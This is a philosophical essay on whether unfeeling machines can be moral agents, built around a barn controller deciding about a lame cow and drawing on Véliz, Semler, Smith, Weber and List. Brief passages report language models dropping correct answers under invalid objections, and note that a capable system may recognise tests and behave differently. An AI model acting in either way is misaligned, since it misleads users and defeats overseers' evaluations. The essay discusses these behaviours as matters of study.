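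This is a serious problem for Véliz, because one can agree with Hume that belief alone moves nobody and still deny that what must be added is a feeling. Véliz could reply that the teacher wants the marker only because of something else she wants, such as sharing what she knows, and that this chain of wants must include something she cares about with feeling. Semler thinks that even the desire to share knowledge needn't feel like anything. She adds that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure, and accept that some people do the right thing simply because it is right. But rejecting that theory doesn't refute Véliz, who claims that the farmer's capacity for feeling is what lets the cow's pain matter to her, not that she calls the vet in order to feel better.

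### Two concepts of pain

A person who has burned her hand knows from experience what pain is like. Semler calls this the first-person concept of pain and contrasts it with a third-person concept, which people use when they think about the pain of others. The third-person concept includes the facts that beings in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is bad. Semler argues that an agent with only the third-person concept would know enough to work out its obligations and meet them.

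Semler supports this with the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees red, but Semler notes that both sides assume she already had the concept of red.

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno uses a similar case to reach the opposite conclusion. He imagines a blind woman with a device that tells her the light frequency of whatever she touches. She can draw most of the inferences about colour that sighted people draw. But Rodogno thinks she can't grasp how colours connect with moods, because that connection depends on how colours look. He argues that someone without moral emotions likewise can't fully grasp what "morally wrong" means. Semler answers that the blind woman can learn that blue calms people,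 and neuroscience can teach her why. She might even guess that red suggests anger, because fire and blood are red.

Semler's answer works best for connections that somebody has already noticed. To judge whether a new combination of colours will upset a hospital's patients, a sighted decorator can look at it, while the blind woman has to reason from similar cases and may get it wrong. She has the concept of colour but can't check how it applies by looking. This supports the claim that experience makes judgment more accurate, but gives little support to the claim that judgment is impossible without it.

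Pain may differ from colour in a way that helps Véliz. Red is neither good nor bad in itself, but pain is bad. *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (Shepherd, 2024) sets out one common explanation, which is that the badness of pain lies in how it feels. Suppose that Mary has instead never been in pain but knows every other fact about it. If this explanation is right, she knows from other people that pain is bad, but she doesn't know what its badness is like.

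But Mary may not need to know this to weigh pain. Semler cites another philosopher, Lidal Dror, who remarked about oppression that the fact that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, matters more than exactly what the hurt feels like. The difficult part is judging how much. Someone who has had both a toothache and a stubbed toe can compare them from memory, but Mary would have to ask people or watch what they give up to avoid each one. The farmer is in much the same position with cow 412, because the cow can't tell her how bad the limp is, and it may not feel as a human limp would.

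### Acting on reasons and understanding them

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts. Suppose a man would injure a bystander by taking the quickest way home. To be responsive, he must notice the danger, count it as a reason against that route, and change his route because of it. He would also have to choose differently if the facts were different. A person can be better at one part than another, as when someone knows that pain counts against an action but is bad at recognizing pain in a face.

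Véliz thinks an agent can change course in response to a reason only if it can "feel the pull" of that reason. Semler replies that this mistakes how people usually decide for how anyone must decide. Suppose we learned that a woman had made many flexible and sensible moral decisions without any feeling influencing them. Semler doubts that anyone would then say she had been unresponsive to reasons.

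A person can respond to moral reasons and still not understand them, as when she follows a rulebook that somebody else wrote. To say what understanding adds, Semler uses a list of six abilities from Alison Hills, another Oxford philosopher. Suppose that it was wrong to leave cow 412 untreated, and that the reason is that the farm could easily have relieved her pain. Someone who understands why it was wrong can:

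1. follow another person's explanation of why it was wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude that it was wrong when she learns about the pain;
4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, such as a calf that a farmer dehorns without pain relief;
5. give the right explanation when somebody tells her only that it was wrong;
6. give the right explanation in the similar case too.

The barn controller has at best a crude version of the third ability, since the weight it gives to pain leads it to call the vet. But the list doesn't mention feeling. A critic might say that Hills leaves out feeling by treating understanding as a matter of reasoning. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa does think that Hills confuses understanding with being able to put it into words. On Sliwa's account, moral understanding is knowing right from wrong, and emotional experience helps people gain it. But she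 accepts that there are other ways to gain it, so Semler can adopt her account too.

The remaining proposal is Véliz's, which requires only that an agent have felt some pain and pleasure. Semler asks how so little experience could enable an agent to understand the suffering of others. A woman who has occasionally been sad doesn't thereby understand depression, and a depressed friend could fairly object if she claimed to. People also think it is wrong to harm an octopus, even though they can't imagine what its suffering is like.

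The octopus example may help Véliz as much as Semler, because people perhaps reason that the octopus feels something like what they feel when they burn a hand, and that this is bad. Semler acknowledges that everyone in her examples has felt something. She also accepts that her case is partly speculative, since no being is known to have moral understanding without consciousness. But she claims that her opponents now bear the burden of explaining why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and what feeling a little pain would add.

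### Psychopaths and autistic people

Véliz uses psychopaths to answer the objection that algorithms lack moral agency only because they aren't yet intelligent enough. Some psychopaths have higher IQs than most people and can report what others think is right and wrong, but they show no real remorse and little sympathy for their victims. She concludes that intelligence doesn't bring moral agency with it. Psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain, but this doesn't contradict her view, because she claims only that feeling is necessary for moral agency, not that it is sufficient. She also cites research in which the psychopaths who tolerated pain best tended to be the most callous, which may mean that dulled pain contributes to indifference.

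According to Semler, the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that autistic people lack empathy but can still deliberate and judge morally, so empathy can't be necessary for moral agency. Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else is feeling, from affective empathy, the ability to feel something of it oneself. Aaltola's argument uses the psychological hypothesis that psychopaths have high cognitive empathy and low affective empathy, while autistic people have the reverse. Aaltola concludes that moral agency needs affective empathy, which an unfeeling machine could not have.

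Kennett and Aaltola can't both be right about how much affective empathy autistic people have. If autistic people have a good deal, Kennett can't cite them as evidence that moral agents can do without it. If they have little, Aaltola can't use it to explain why they are moral agents and psychopaths are not. Semler adds that psychopaths may be bad moral agents, who understand morality but lack the motivation to follow it. Their trouble may instead come from a general weakness in governing themselves.

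Both groups can feel pain, so neither shows what an agent without any feeling would be like. Psychopaths are also a poor guide to how such an agent would treat a cow, because they have desires of their own that sympathy does little to restrain. The controller has no desires that compete with the cow's welfare unless an engineer gives it some. Semler suggests that an unfeeling agent might have more desires on behalf of others than for itself, because it would get no enjoyment from satisfying its own desires.

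### Vulcans

The philosopher David Chalmers's imaginary "Vulcans" provide a better test. They are conscious but never feel happiness, suffering, pleasure or pain. They may still want to advance science or help the people around them, and Chalmers says they value these goals even though achieving them brings no pleasure.

A Vulcan vet in the barn might see cow 412 limping, think about what the limp means for the cow, and treat her even though doing so leaves the vet worse off. If the vet values the cow's relief, step 2 of Véliz's argument is false. Véliz can't defend the step by pointing out that the vet is conscious, because she holds that the capacity for pleasure and pain is what matters for moral agency. She would have to say that the vet only seems to value anything.

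DeGrazia would probably agree with her. Shepherd reports that he discusses a similar case, of angels who do what is right because it is right but have no feelings about it, and wonders whether "values" is the correct word for what they have. Chalmers, by contrast, stipulates that Vulcans value their goals. The case therefore shows where the two sides disagree but gives neither much reason to change its view.

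Vulcans may also be impossible, since perhaps any mind capable of such goals would have some good or bad feelings, such as curiosity or a sense of effort. Shepherd thinks this is hard to defend as a general rule, because people have little trouble talking about desires that aren't conscious. He is mainly interested in whether a Vulcan's life matters morally, but one of his arguments also applies to valuing. Jonathan Birch had suggested that a Vulcan's consciousness matters because the Vulcan consciously registers whether its goals succeed or fail. Shepherd asks why this has to be conscious, since a zombie could also register success or failure. Likewise, if the Vulcan vet can value the cow's relief without any good or bad feeling, it is hard to see what her remaining experiences, such as the sight of the barn, contribute to the valuing. Anyone who accepts that Vulcans value things therefore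 has some reason to say the same of zombies.

### Does feeling make judgment more accurate?

Semler accepts that feelings help people to judge well. Empathy draws their attention to what matters in other people's lives, and without it they might miss a moral problem or notice it too late to act. But she thinks something other than feelings could serve the same purpose.

Feelings can also mislead. Semler cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration would not affect them. On the farm, feelings could lead the farmer to call the vet sooner for a friendly cow than for one that kicks, or to keep a favourite cow alive and in pain because she can't bear to lose her. The controller would make neither mistake, but it might miss a kind of distress it wasn't set up to detect.

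Whether a decision-maker that feels weighs suffering more accurately probably depends on the task, and finding out requires comparing actual decisions. Véliz's example of the crying child supports her view, at least against systems that follow a fixed list of rules. But Semler points out that if the problem is that rules can't capture morality, it comes from how engineers build the machine, not from its lack of consciousness. An unfeeling system that learned from many examples would not have this weakness, though it might have others.

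The claim that feeling is necessary has weaker support. It rests mostly on the intuition that someone who had never suffered could not really understand suffering, and Semler has no example that refutes it. But the arguments offered for the claim tend to support other conclusions. Rodogno's blind woman lacks a way to check her judgments, and the case of psychopaths shows that people who can feel pain may still be indifferent to the pain of others.

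### Can anyone persuade an algorithm now?

In 2021 Véliz wrote that "You cannot *persuade* an algorithm" by giving it good reasons, and that one can only programme it one way or another. This is still true of the barn controller, but it is no longer obviously true of language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can discuss a decision in ordinary words. Suppose the farm asks one for advice and it recommends slaughtering cow 412. If the farmer replies that the cow had her hooves trimmed yesterday and that the limp will probably pass in a few days, the model may well withdraw its recommendation without being reprogrammed.

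But a system that changes its answer hasn't necessarily responded to a reason. Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), cites a 2023 experiment in which language models often abandoned correct answers when the user raised invalid objections. If the model would spare cow 412 for a bad argument as readily as for a good one, it isn't responding to the farmer's reasons. Semler also doubts that such models have the abilities on Hills's list, especially those that involve new cases. In one set of experiments, their answers to moral and legal questions often correlated closely with people's but differed in systematic ways. These models date from 2023 and 2024, though, and later ones may do better.

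Semler also raises an objection that does not depend on how well a model performs. Developers train language models partly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. A model may refuse to repeat a racist stereotype because raters marked such answers down, even if its answer includes a statement that racism is wrong. She compares this to a man who doesn't tell a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him, which isn't a moral reason. Semler acknowledges that children also learn from praise and scolding, but she thinks they later learn to reflect on moral principles, and she saw no sign that models trained in this way could do the same.

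Evidence about how language models behave can't refute the strictest version of Véliz's claim, but only because her definition of a reason already requires feeling. For her, a reason is something that matters to an agent, and nothing matters to an agent that feels nothing. However sensibly a model revised its advice about the cow, it would not be responding to a reason in her sense. Someone who doesn't share that definition needs a further argument for it.

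### A sense of justice without feelings

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) offer a different way to tell whether someone is acting for a moral reason. They start from John Rawls's political philosophy, in which persons are beings with two "moral powers". The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, the ability to understand, apply and act from principles of justice. The second is a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, a view of what makes life worthwhile. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person in this political sense.

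The hardest part of Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's case concerns acting *from* principles, since Rawls wanted citizens to do more than behave in accordance with them. They say Rawls cared about this difference because he worried about citizens who obey fair rules only while it suits them and would stop once they had the upper hand. Such citizens are unreliable, whatever they may feel. On this view, someone acts from a principle if they would keep to it across a wide range of circumstances, including those in which they would benefit from breaking it. The man with the joke fails this test, because he would tell it in a room without women.

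Researchers could test a machine in the same way, and more easily than they could test a person. They might simulate a vote many times, placing the system sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, to see whether it applies the same principles in both. They can also alter a language model's internal activity to find out which premise led to a conclusion. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that a capable system may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

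Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's account of the second moral power contradicts Véliz more directly. Rawls wrote that people's affections make the flourishing of others part of their own good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that a lasting disposition to weigh the flourishing of others, and to act for their sake, could play the same role in a machine. "Valuing others does not reduce to having warm feelings toward them," they write. That seems true of people too, since a farmer who gets up at three in the morning for a sick cow may feel mostly tired. Véliz could reply that the farmer got up because she can suffer herself.

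Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any current AI system has either power, but they think the leading language models can identify what matters morally in new cases and can reason about it more consistently than typical human subjects when the wording changes. They cite a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues in which raters judged the models' moral reasoning at least as good as people's when the morally important features of a case were clear, and worse when they were not. This is roughly what one would expect if feeling helps people notice what matters. But the study doesn't show that a lack of feeling caused the difference, and better training might remove it.

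*Artificial Persons* also addresses a narrower question than the one about the barn. Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens with very different philosophies could share, so it had to avoid disputed theories of the mind. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give this as one reason to leave sentience out of the definition. Their other main reason is that feeling would add nothing citizens need to cooperate on fair terms. The first reason doesn't bind someone asking whether a controller can value a cow, and the second doesn't obviously apply, because cows are not parties to the cooperation.

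Rawls thought that people owe animals compassion and humanity, but that justice holds only between persons. A machine with a perfect sense of justice might therefore lack the compassion cow 412 needs from it, and compassion, in the ordinary sense of the word, is a feeling. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could say that here too a reliable disposition to relieve suffering would serve as well as the feeling. To find out whether a machine had that disposition, researchers would have to see what it did when an animal's pain was expensive to treat and the machine had no sign that anyone was checking.

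## Does good judgment require having something at stake?

The third version of the case against the barn controller starts from the fact that people often judge carelessly when the result makes no difference to them. On this view, good judgment requires a kind of caring, and computers can't care because nothing goes well or badly for them. The American philosopher John Haugeland expressed this view in 1979, when he wrote that computers "don't give a damn".

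### Haugeland and the pet rat

In "Understanding Natural Language", Haugeland asked what a machine would need to understand ordinary English. *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's lecture notes on the paper, goes through the obstacles he listed. Some concern knowledge. For example, a reader of "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" takes "it" to mean the raincoat because she knows why people put wet coats in bathtubs. Haugeland thought the deepest obstacle, which he called existential holism, was of a different kind.

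Haugeland's example was a friend who kept a tame white rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled it out, and the passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", some closer to "stupid" and some closer to "bashful". Haugeland argued that a translator could choose the right one only by seeing why the incident was embarrassing, which would require a sense of itself as something that matters to it and that events can compromise.

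As a prediction about translation, this view now looks wrong. A current language model will almost certainly choose a word for "bashful" and can explain why the story is funny. Either such models have the sense of self that Haugeland had in mind, which few people believe, or choosing the right word doesn't require one. In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) defends the older view by treating "giving a damn" as a condition of any understanding at all. He takes the phrase to mean caring and being able to take responsibility. On that reading, a model can translate the story well without understanding it. But then the view no longer predicts that the model will make mistakes, so it is less useful to someone deciding whether to trust a machine to look after a cow.

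Another of Haugeland's examples, a fable of Aesop's, bears more directly on the barn. A snake kills a farmer's son, the farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake bites the farm's animals. The farmer then brings the snake sweetmeats and suggests they make friends, since they are now even. The snake refuses, because the farmer can never forget his son, nor the snake its tail. The farmer has assumed that the losses cancel out. The controller relies on a similar assumption whenever it weighs a day of cow 412's pain against $10 worth of milk. Perhaps a decision-maker that cared would know which losses can't be offset like this. An engineer could also give the controller a list of losses never to offset, if anyone could write a complete one.

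### Reckoning and judgment

Haugeland was a major influence on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who thought that no such list could be complete. Smith developed the idea in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk from the same year, he distinguishes two kinds of intelligence. Reckoning is calculation, at which computers excel. Judgment is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it has to suit the situation.

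A reckoning system works on whatever representations it receives, but a system with judgment is concerned with the world they represent. Smith gives an example in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. If his coffee cup seemed to leap two inches into the air, he would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had bumped the desk, and he would look for the mistake. Similarly, a sensor in the barn might report that cow 412's temperature has risen six degrees in a minute. A controller that only reckons adds her to a list, while a farmer checks whether the sensor has come loose.

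An engineer could add a rule that rejects impossible temperatures, but Smith thinks the categories can be wrong as well as the readings. A review in the London Review of Books retells his comparison between a map of the islands in Georgian Bay, Ontario, and an aerial photograph of them. Every island has a clear edge on the map, but the photograph also shows the land under the water, which makes it hard to say where each island ends or even how many there are. Somebody likewise had to decide where to draw the line between "lame" and "healthy", and good judgment includes noticing when that line is in the wrong place for a particular cow. Smith says this is why people entrust childcare to adults, since a child might follow every instruction and still let something terrible happen.

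Smith also holds that this kind of vigilance requires a system to care about the truth and to be vulnerable to real threats. He concluded that neither deep learning nor any other approach proposed at the time would lead to genuine intelligence. He still expected reckoning systems to transform human life, and he thought people should use them only if they were prepared to take responsibility for every category, inference step and piece of data involved. Hauser, in a review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, sums up the practical advice as always applying human judgment when using such systems. Smith doubted that asking a system to explain itself would be enough, since it would have to reduce a very detailed process to the crude categories that caused the problem.

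After Brian Cantwell Smith's death, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* that his verdict on AI remains true. She counts gold medals in mathematics competitions and complex computer code as feats of reckoning. But programs that write code now also run it, read the error messages and revise their work, sometimes after finding that they had misunderstood the problem. Correcting their picture of the world in response to what happens in it is at least part of what Smith asked for. He would have said that the difference between right and wrong must also matter to the program. His standard therefore combines observable conduct with a caring that is supposed to lie behind it, and machines may acquire much of the conduct without settling the dispute about whether they care.

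### The judge who owns part of the farm

Courts exclude judges who stand to gain or lose from a case, which suggests that having something at stake may not improve judgment. Suppose an animal welfare inspector asks a court to take cow 412's herd away from the farm, and the judge owns a tenth of the business. She must withdraw because of her share and leave the case to a colleague who has no stake in it.

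This is consistent with Smith's description of judgment as "dispassionate", which Mitchell explains as meaning fair and open-minded, but also caring about the world. The second judge has no stake in the outcome, but she may still be committed to getting it right. If so, she reads the vet's report properly, reconsiders when a witness contradicts it, and would be troubled to learn that she had made a mistake. The first judge may be just as conscientious, but nobody, including her, can be sure that her share in the farm isn't affecting what she notices.

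A defender of stakes could reply that the second judge is still a vulnerable human being, with a reputation and a conscience, and that withdrawal removes only one stake. That is true, but many legal systems try to reduce other stakes too, for example by giving judges secure tenure so that they won't lose their jobs over an unpopular ruling. This would be an odd policy if vulnerability in general made people judge better. The second judge still has her conscience, but a conscience is a stake in getting the decision right, so the defence again relies on commitment. The defender might add that someone who had never risked losing anything couldn't know what losing a herd means to a farmer. This is close to Véliz's argument about pain and has the same weakness.

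The controller has no stake in the outcome, because it gains nothing whether cow 412 lives or dies. By the standard that courts apply, this counts in its favour, but it doesn't make the controller impartial. A controller that counts only the farm's money still favours one side, like an arbitrator who takes instructions from one of the parties. The owner, who does have a stake, sets the monetary value it assigns to pain. Making the controller precarious, as some enactivists might suggest, would only add the kind of stake that courts try to exclude.

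The barn controller lacks commitment. It doesn't look at the cow or check whether its categories fit her. A better machine might do both. It is more doubtful that any machine could be troubled by its mistakes, but it is also unclear how much that matters. A judge who would be ashamed of a careless ruling probably reads more carefully when nobody is checking, but something other than shame might keep a machine careful. So the argument from stakes works better as an argument from commitment. Lack of commitment is a real fault in the barn controller, but the argument doesn't show that every machine must have it.

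### Can anyone write good judgment down?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection that would hold for machines however much they improved. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they wrote about autonomous weapons, but their two arguments don't depend on anything peculiar to war. The first runs as follows:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if someone can reduce moral judgment to a set of rules.
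2. Nobody can do that.
3. So machines can't exercise moral judgment.

For step 2, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser draw on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtly and thoughtfully a person drew up a moral code, she would meet cases where applying it mechanically would strike her as wrong. The three leave open what judgment requires instead. Candidates include consciousness and practical wisdom, and they think no programmed computer could have either.

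In *A case for "killer robots"*, Arandjelović (2023) gives a more mundane explanation of why nobody has managed to write the rules down: people judge inconsistently and disagree with one another. He accuses the critics of demanding more of machines than of people. This is partly right, but inconsistency doesn't explain McDowell's cases, in which a thoughtful person may have perfectly steady values and still see that her own rule has given the wrong answer.

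Step 1 is the weaker premise because, like Véliz's objection about rules, it doesn't account for systems that learn from examples. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, an experimental system that learned from people's verdicts on everyday situations and so didn't need a principle for each one. In the paper's examples, driving on a flat tyre is judged bad, while wearing the least soiled pair of underwear instead of doing the laundry is judged okay.

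McDowell denied that anyone could state general principles that settle every case. A trained network is a finite set of numbers and a procedure for using them, so it could be called a code of a sort, but its numbers aren't statements of general principles. The argument would cover such systems only if step 1 were about computation of any kind and step 2 were the claim that no computation could reproduce good judgment. McDowell's examples don't show that, and Arandjelović points out that human brains obey the laws of physics too.

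Learning from examples brings other problems. A controller trained on the decisions of farmers who slaughter lame cows early will learn to do the same. It may also fail in cases unlike any in its training, where McDowell's thoughtful person would notice that something was wrong. These faults vary from one system to another, so they are reasons to test each one rather than an objection in principle. The move to learning systems weakens Smith's view less. He attributed their success to not depending on rules written in advance, and still called what they do reckoning.

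Susanne Burri replied differently in 2018, though Arandjelović, who reports her argument, finds it too cautious. She argued that a machine doesn't need moral judgment if a conscientious person uses it only where simple conditions are enough to make its action permissible. For example, the farmer could let the controller call the vet for any cow with a high fever, but make decisions about slaughter herself.

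### The right act without the right reason

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument is that even a machine that always did the right thing would not act *for* the reasons that make its actions right. Acting for a reason takes an attitude such as a belief or a desire, and they think something that runs on algorithms can't have one. To show why this matters, they imagine a racist soldier who kills only the people he may lawfully kill, but does it out of hatred. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war, even if his conduct was faultless.

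Véliz and Semler give the main arguments about whether a machine can act for reasons. Arandjelović adds a simpler one, that a reason is just a representation of knowledge that moves an agent to act, whether it is stored in neurons or in a network's numbers. This definition seems too broad, since a thermostat that switches on a barn's fans would also have a reason.

Burri mainly complained that people who make this argument don't explain why reasons should matter if the conduct is perfect. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also describe a sociopathic soldier, who feels no force in moral reasons. Burri replied that such a soldier behaves well only because someone else keeps him under control, whereas the imagined machine does right without anyone restraining it. The racist soldier has a bad reason, while the machine, on Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's account, has none, so people may simply be reacting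 to his hatred.

The argument does support a more modest claim, that an act can be right without being to the agent's credit, as when a shopkeeper gives honest change only because the police are watching. Whether the agent deserves credit makes no difference to Cow 412. It might matter to a defendant, who can reasonably want whoever sends her to prison to believe that she deserves it.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that other considerations can outweigh their objection. They distinguish mistakes about the facts, mistakes of moral judgment and mistakes in carrying out a decision, and concede that machines may make fewer factual mistakes and fewer mistakes in carrying out decisions. In the barn, examples of the three kinds would be missing a limp, giving no weight to the pain, and calling the vet too late. In an invented example, the farmer misses 20 of every 100 lame cows and the controller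 misses 5. If the controller calls the vet for every lame cow it finds, choosing the farmer because she would act for better reasons leaves 15 more cows in pain.

### Decisions that computers ought not to make

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, objected to giving computers certain decisions, whatever their abilities. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he allowed that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, if only in the sense that they can flip coins. "The point is that they ought not be given such tasks," he wrote, in a passage that *Judging Computation* quotes. He added that they might sometimes reach the correct decision, but always on a basis that no human being should accept.

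According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of Weizenbaum's book, he distinguished deciding, a computation that a program could carry out, from choosing, which comes from judgment and takes in emotions and other things that mathematics leaves out. Lecture notes in the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* give his example of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but didn't feel strongly enough to oppose it on moral grounds, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. They had found a different means without questioning the end. These scientists had feelings and consciences, so Weizenbaum disliked a way of thinking that people can fall into without computers.

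Because Weizenbaum's claim is about what computers ought to do, a more capable computer can't refute it. But the claim still needs a justification, and if the justification is that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom, as he also believed, then it depends on their abilities after all. He also proposed two tests for which uses of computers to reject, which Stephen Downes finds the weaker part of his case. The first rules out whatever ought to disgust every civilised person, and the second whatever clearly has irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects. His example for the second was automatic speech recognition, now an ordinary feature of mobile phones. He may have been right to worry about what governments would do with it, but a test that rules out dictation software is too broad.

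If the controller calls the vet unnecessarily, the farm loses $150, but nobody can undo a slaughter. That irreversibility is a good reason to take more care over slaughter, for instance by requiring a second examination. But it justifies giving a human the final decision only if she is less likely to be wrong than the controller.

### Do people meet the standard?

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk made a similar point about Smith in 2023. She thinks his idea of judgment may be a good ideal of intelligence but argues that it is too demanding to settle when people should use AI. Smith admitted that people often fall short of it. So besides knowing that people are capable of judgment, we need to know how often they exercise it well, what happens when they don't, and whether the results are worse than a machine's mistakes. The dairy farmers in the Wisconsin survey were all capable of judgment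 in Smith's sense, yet they didn't always put the cow first. Hauser likewise asks what adding human judgment would achieve when the people concerned are racist or sexist.

Pamuk also notes that definitions of intelligence tend to change once machines meet them. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, people saw great feats of mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but once machines could calculate, people dismissed calculation as mindless. She adds that Smith's standard rests on an existentialist outlook that many people don't share. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, might see no need for authentic engagement with the world and ask only for data and a good calculation. But these may not be enough, because even a utilitarian has to decide how bad a day of limping is for a cow before doing the calculation.

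Smith could reply that an ideal is useful even when people fail to reach it. A neighbour can tell the farmer that she is sending cow 412 to slaughter out of habit, and the farmer may recognise this and change her mind. People can correct one another's judgment by appealing to a shared standard. Engineers can correct a controller too, and the correction applies to every cow at once, but somebody has to notice the fault first.

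Smith also gives no test for telling which tasks need judgment. Pamuk finds a possible one in the work of the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, that political decisions need judgment while purely technical ones need only reckoning. Measuring a cow's gait would then be technical, but how much her pain should count against the farm's income is political, since people with different values and interests disagree about it. On this test, people would decide how much weight to give pain, and the controller could sort the herd each morning. But unforeseen cases, such as a lame cow with a newborn calf, turn up during the sorting, and something or someone must then notice that the weighting no longer fits. A controller that passed such cases to the farmer would need much less than Smith's full standard of judgment, though more than the present one has.

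## Do institutions have the same limits as machines?

The German sociologist Max Weber wrote that bureaucracy decides "without regard for persons", and he considered this its strength. In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, after his death, he argued that a bureaucracy works better the more completely it excludes love, hatred and other personal feelings from official business. An official who follows the rules treats his cousin's application like a stranger's, and both applicants can predict his decision. Véliz criticizes algorithms for feeling nothing when they decide about people, but Weber thought a good official should come close to feeling nothing while at work.

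An official can disregard persons in two ways, though. He can ignore who they are, which makes him impartial, or he can ignore what his decision will do to them. Weber was praising impartiality, but a rulebook tends to encourage both, because it mentions only the circumstances its writers thought of. In 1918 Weber himself called bureaucratic organisation a living machine and feared that, together with the lifeless machines in factories, it might one day leave people powerless.

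The political philosopher Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody". In *On Violence* (1970), she argued that this made it the most tyrannical kind of government, because people have no one they can ask to answer for what it does. People still make the decisions, but each of them can point to the rules or to someone else. Arendt didn't think this excused them. In an essay on personal responsibility, she remarked that if a defendant says he was only a cog in a machine, the court will ask why he became one.

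### A verdict that no judge supports

Arendt's charge would look different if the organisation itself were an agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are group agents, which form and act on their own beliefs and aims, distinct from those of their members. One reason to take this idea seriously is the doctrinal paradox, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges.

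Suppose three judges must decide whether to take a neglected herd away from its owner. The law says they must do so if the cows suffered serious pain and the farm could reasonably have prevented it, and otherwise they must not. They answer as follows:

| | Did the cows suffer serious pain? | Could the farm have prevented it? | Take the herd away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
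| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's views are consistent. If the court votes only on the final question, the owner keeps the herd, but the court can't explain why, because most of its members think the cows suffered and most think the farm could have prevented it. If the court votes on the two conditions and then applies the law, it takes the herd away, although two of the three judges think it shouldn't.

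Now suppose the law adds a third condition, that the cows would be better off elsewhere. Judge A rejects only this condition, while B and C accept it and vote on the others as before. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the court takes the herd away even though all three judges think it should stay. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that it may not be plausible to hold members individually responsible when a group acts on a view that none of them holds.

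List and Pettit proved that other procedures besides majority voting have this problem. Roughly, no procedure can guarantee the group a complete and consistent set of views if it treats all members alike and settles every question in the same way, using only their votes on that question. But the court's verdict comes only from votes and a rule for combining them that a pocket calculator could apply. The paradox shows that a court's view can differ from its members' views, but it doesn't show that the court understands or cares about cows.

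### Can a company feel guilty?

Peter French argued in 1979 that companies are moral agents. Courtenage explains in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (2023) that French relied on a company's internal decision structure, which consists of its chart of roles and its policies for making decisions. This structure turns what a few managers do into something the company does.

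List argues that economists and political scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents with beliefs and goals. He thinks that if an explanation can't do without something, we have provisional grounds to believe it exists. To be responsible, an agent must also be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and act on that judgement, and it must have the necessary information and control. List thinks some companies meet these conditions, for example through their ethics committees and compliance departments. Outsiders can challenge such a company with reasons and ask it to justify itself.

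List also describes a case in which blaming individuals seemed inadequate. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the whole company had been sloppy about safety, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Treating the company as a moral agent would fill this gap in responsibility. But List admits that wanting someone to blame isn't enough to justify this, since a hurricane also does harm and nobody can sensibly blame it.

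Some philosophers doubt that groups are agents. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's account with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals come to coordinate their intentions. If a company is only individuals coordinating their intentions, then people make its decisions and there is no further agent to compare with a machine.

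Amy Sepinwall, a legal scholar, objects to corporate moral agency for a reason closer to Véliz's. She argues that blame makes sense only if its target can feel guilt, and companies have no emotions. The philosophers Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that a company can have a functional equivalent of guilt, a state that plays the same role as guilt without the feeling. For example, a dairy company might conclude that it had wronged its lame cows by not treating them, and this might lead it to change its rules and check more carefully that staff followed them.

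If the company changed its rules after a newspaper story, it might only have been protecting its reputation. That is less plausible if it changed them when no outsider knew. Sepinwall could still say that a company that changes its rules without feeling any pain hasn't really internalized the blame. But the new rules matter more to the cows than whether anyone felt bad. If a functional equivalent of guilt is enough for a company, it is hard to say why it wouldn't be enough for a machine.

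### The parity argument

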